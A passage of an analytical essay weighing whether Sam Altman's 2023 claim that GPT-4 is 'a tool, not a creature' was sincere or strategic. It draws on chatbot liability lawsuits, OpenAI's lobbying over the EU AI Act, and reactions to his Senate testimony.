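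Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A mother sued Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters, over her son's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbot was a service. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* states that the judge rejected this argument, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. Both are partly right. The judge let the claims about design, such as the lack of age checks, go ahead, but ruled only on whether the case could continue. The parties settled before anyone decided whether the product was defective.

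OpenAI has used a different argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence resembles the one a hammer manufacturer would offer, but the comparison does not fully fit, because OpenAI monitors ChatGPT for forbidden uses, while a manufacturer has no record of how customers use its hammers.

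In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that under the main federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Techdirt commented that the hard part is working out which person. The judges in effect treated the agent as a tool but left open whether to blame its user or its maker.

These court papers show that OpenAI now finds it useful to argue that users are responsible. They are weak evidence about 2023, and nothing suggests that Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" to prepare for a lawsuit.

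### Shaping regulation in Brussels

There is better evidence for regulation, because some of OpenAI's private lobbying has become public. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents about the European Union's draft AI Act that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The draft set strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight for companies with "high-risk" systems.

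Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, the employees were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems, which have many uses, as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with some answers to that question.

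OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could put it to high-risk uses. IBM later made the same version of the tool argument to the Senate, locating the danger in how AI is used rather than in the technology itself. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on the companies that chose to apply AI to something risky, which would usually be companies other than Microsoft and Google.

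OpenAI opposed a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or pictures could falsely appear to be the authentic work of a human. It argued that labeling such material and telling users they were dealing with an AI would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or writing exam questions for a person to review. Finally, it made a reasonable request to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

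OpenAI got much of this. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI told Time it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But larger companies were asking for similar things, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

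OpenAI's spokesperson told Perrigo that policymakers had requested the overview, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that the company supported the EU's aim of making sure people build and use AI tools safely. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now found OpenAI's position confusing. As he saw it, the company asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

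The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because Altman had asked the senators to license only future systems and the white paper was about existing ones. But both positions suited OpenAI well, since it welcomed rules for the future and resisted them for products it was already selling. In May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. The threat is better evidence of the company's priorities than his praise for a hypothetical agency, because he made it when a real law looked likely to burden OpenAI.

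Influencing regulation was therefore certainly one of OpenAI's purposes, as it is for almost any company that lobbies. The documents are less informative about the phrase Altman used with Fridman. Before he publicly contrasted tools with creatures, OpenAI had already argued, in the dry language of risk categories, that its models were not dangerous in themselves.

### "This is not social media"

Altman told Klobuchar that "this is not social media" and that the response therefore needed to be different. This was the closest he came to stating a purpose for his reassurances. Senator after senator had said that Congress failed to regulate social media in time, and a company that looked like the next Facebook could expect harsher treatment because of that regret.

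Altman had decent reasons for the distinction besides the one about a single user and a draft. In Hendrix's transcript, he tells Hawley that OpenAI did not build profiles of its users to sell advertising, and tells Ossoff that it tried not to design systems that "maximize for engagement". He also declined to claim the protection of Section 230, which counts against a purely cynical reading. Section 230 was social media companies' most valuable legal protection, and someone who only wanted to avoid blame would have tried to keep it.

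The difference has since narrowed. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." In January 2026 the company announced that it would test them in ChatGPT. Plaintiffs suing AI companies argue that Section 230 does not cover human-like design, lasting memory of past conversations or features that keep people talking, according to defence lawyers writing for Mondaq.

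Altman had wanted senators to treat chatbots differently from social media, but those plaintiffs are borrowing from the social media cases. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded her millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her, regardless of the content she saw there. Meta intends to appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people who sue AI companies will make the same argument about design.

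### The cynical reading and the sincere one

Some listeners immediately suspected that the reassurances were marketing. Brooke Gladstone, the host of On the Media, called the Senate hearing "one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever". Will Oremus of the Washington Post agreed. He called it "a hero pose" to spend a week in the news as a man whose technology could destroy the world and who was offering to help prevent it. He warned the audience against believing that the person building the leading systems was also the one to save everybody from them.

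Oremus's better argument was that Altman did not ask for three rules: a duty to get artists' consent before training on their work, a duty to disclose training data, and liability for harmful answers. The criticism about consent is fair. When Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman to commit to getting consent from songwriters, he said creators should benefit and have control, but did not commit to getting their consent. Marcus asked repeatedly for openness about training data, and Altman did not offer it. Oremus went too far on liability when he said Altman did not think companies should be held responsible, because Altman had told Graham that they should have clear responsibility.

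Other critics accepted that chatbots were tools, not creatures, but saw this as a reason for stricter rules on their makers rather than as a reassurance. That March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the pause letter with a statement that dismissed its "digital minds" as imaginary and argued that accountability lies with the builders, not the artefacts. Oremus complained that the senators had invited none of the critics of large language models from Google's ethical AI team, where Gebru had worked.

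Altman's request for licences raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Marcus brought this up at the hearing when Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the dangers of a new agency. He warned of rules that look impressive but change little, except that small companies cannot afford to follow them. Altman had just said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and should spare start-ups and independent researchers. A company that simply wanted to burden its small rivals would ask for the opposite, but OpenAI might still have hoped to help write the rules for the leaders.

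Several people who heard Altman took him more or less at his word. Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall a large company ever pleading with the Senate to regulate it. Blumenthal hoped the rest of the industry would follow Altman's and Montgomery's example. But he warned that companies would run "circles" around a new agency if it lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

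Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Center for AI and Digital Policy and had signed the pause letter, took a position between the two. On Democracy Now!'s *AI Expert*, Amy Goodman asked him whether Altman wanted regulation only so that companies could help shape it. Rotenberg did not address Altman's motives. He welcomed Altman's support for legislation and thought the hearing was very good, but did not want Altman to be "the center of attention", because researchers and campaigners had been giving the same warnings for years.

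The evidence favors the sincere reading of the phrase itself. Altman was broadly right about what GPT-4 was, he gave his reason before he was under much pressure to, and he told the senators that his industry could do great harm. The cynical reading better explains what OpenAI asked of governments, since it was more specific about the rules it opposed than about those it wanted. Neither side has seen the messages OpenAI's staff sent one another in the spring of 2023. The California lawsuits may eventually reveal some of them, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages before a trial.
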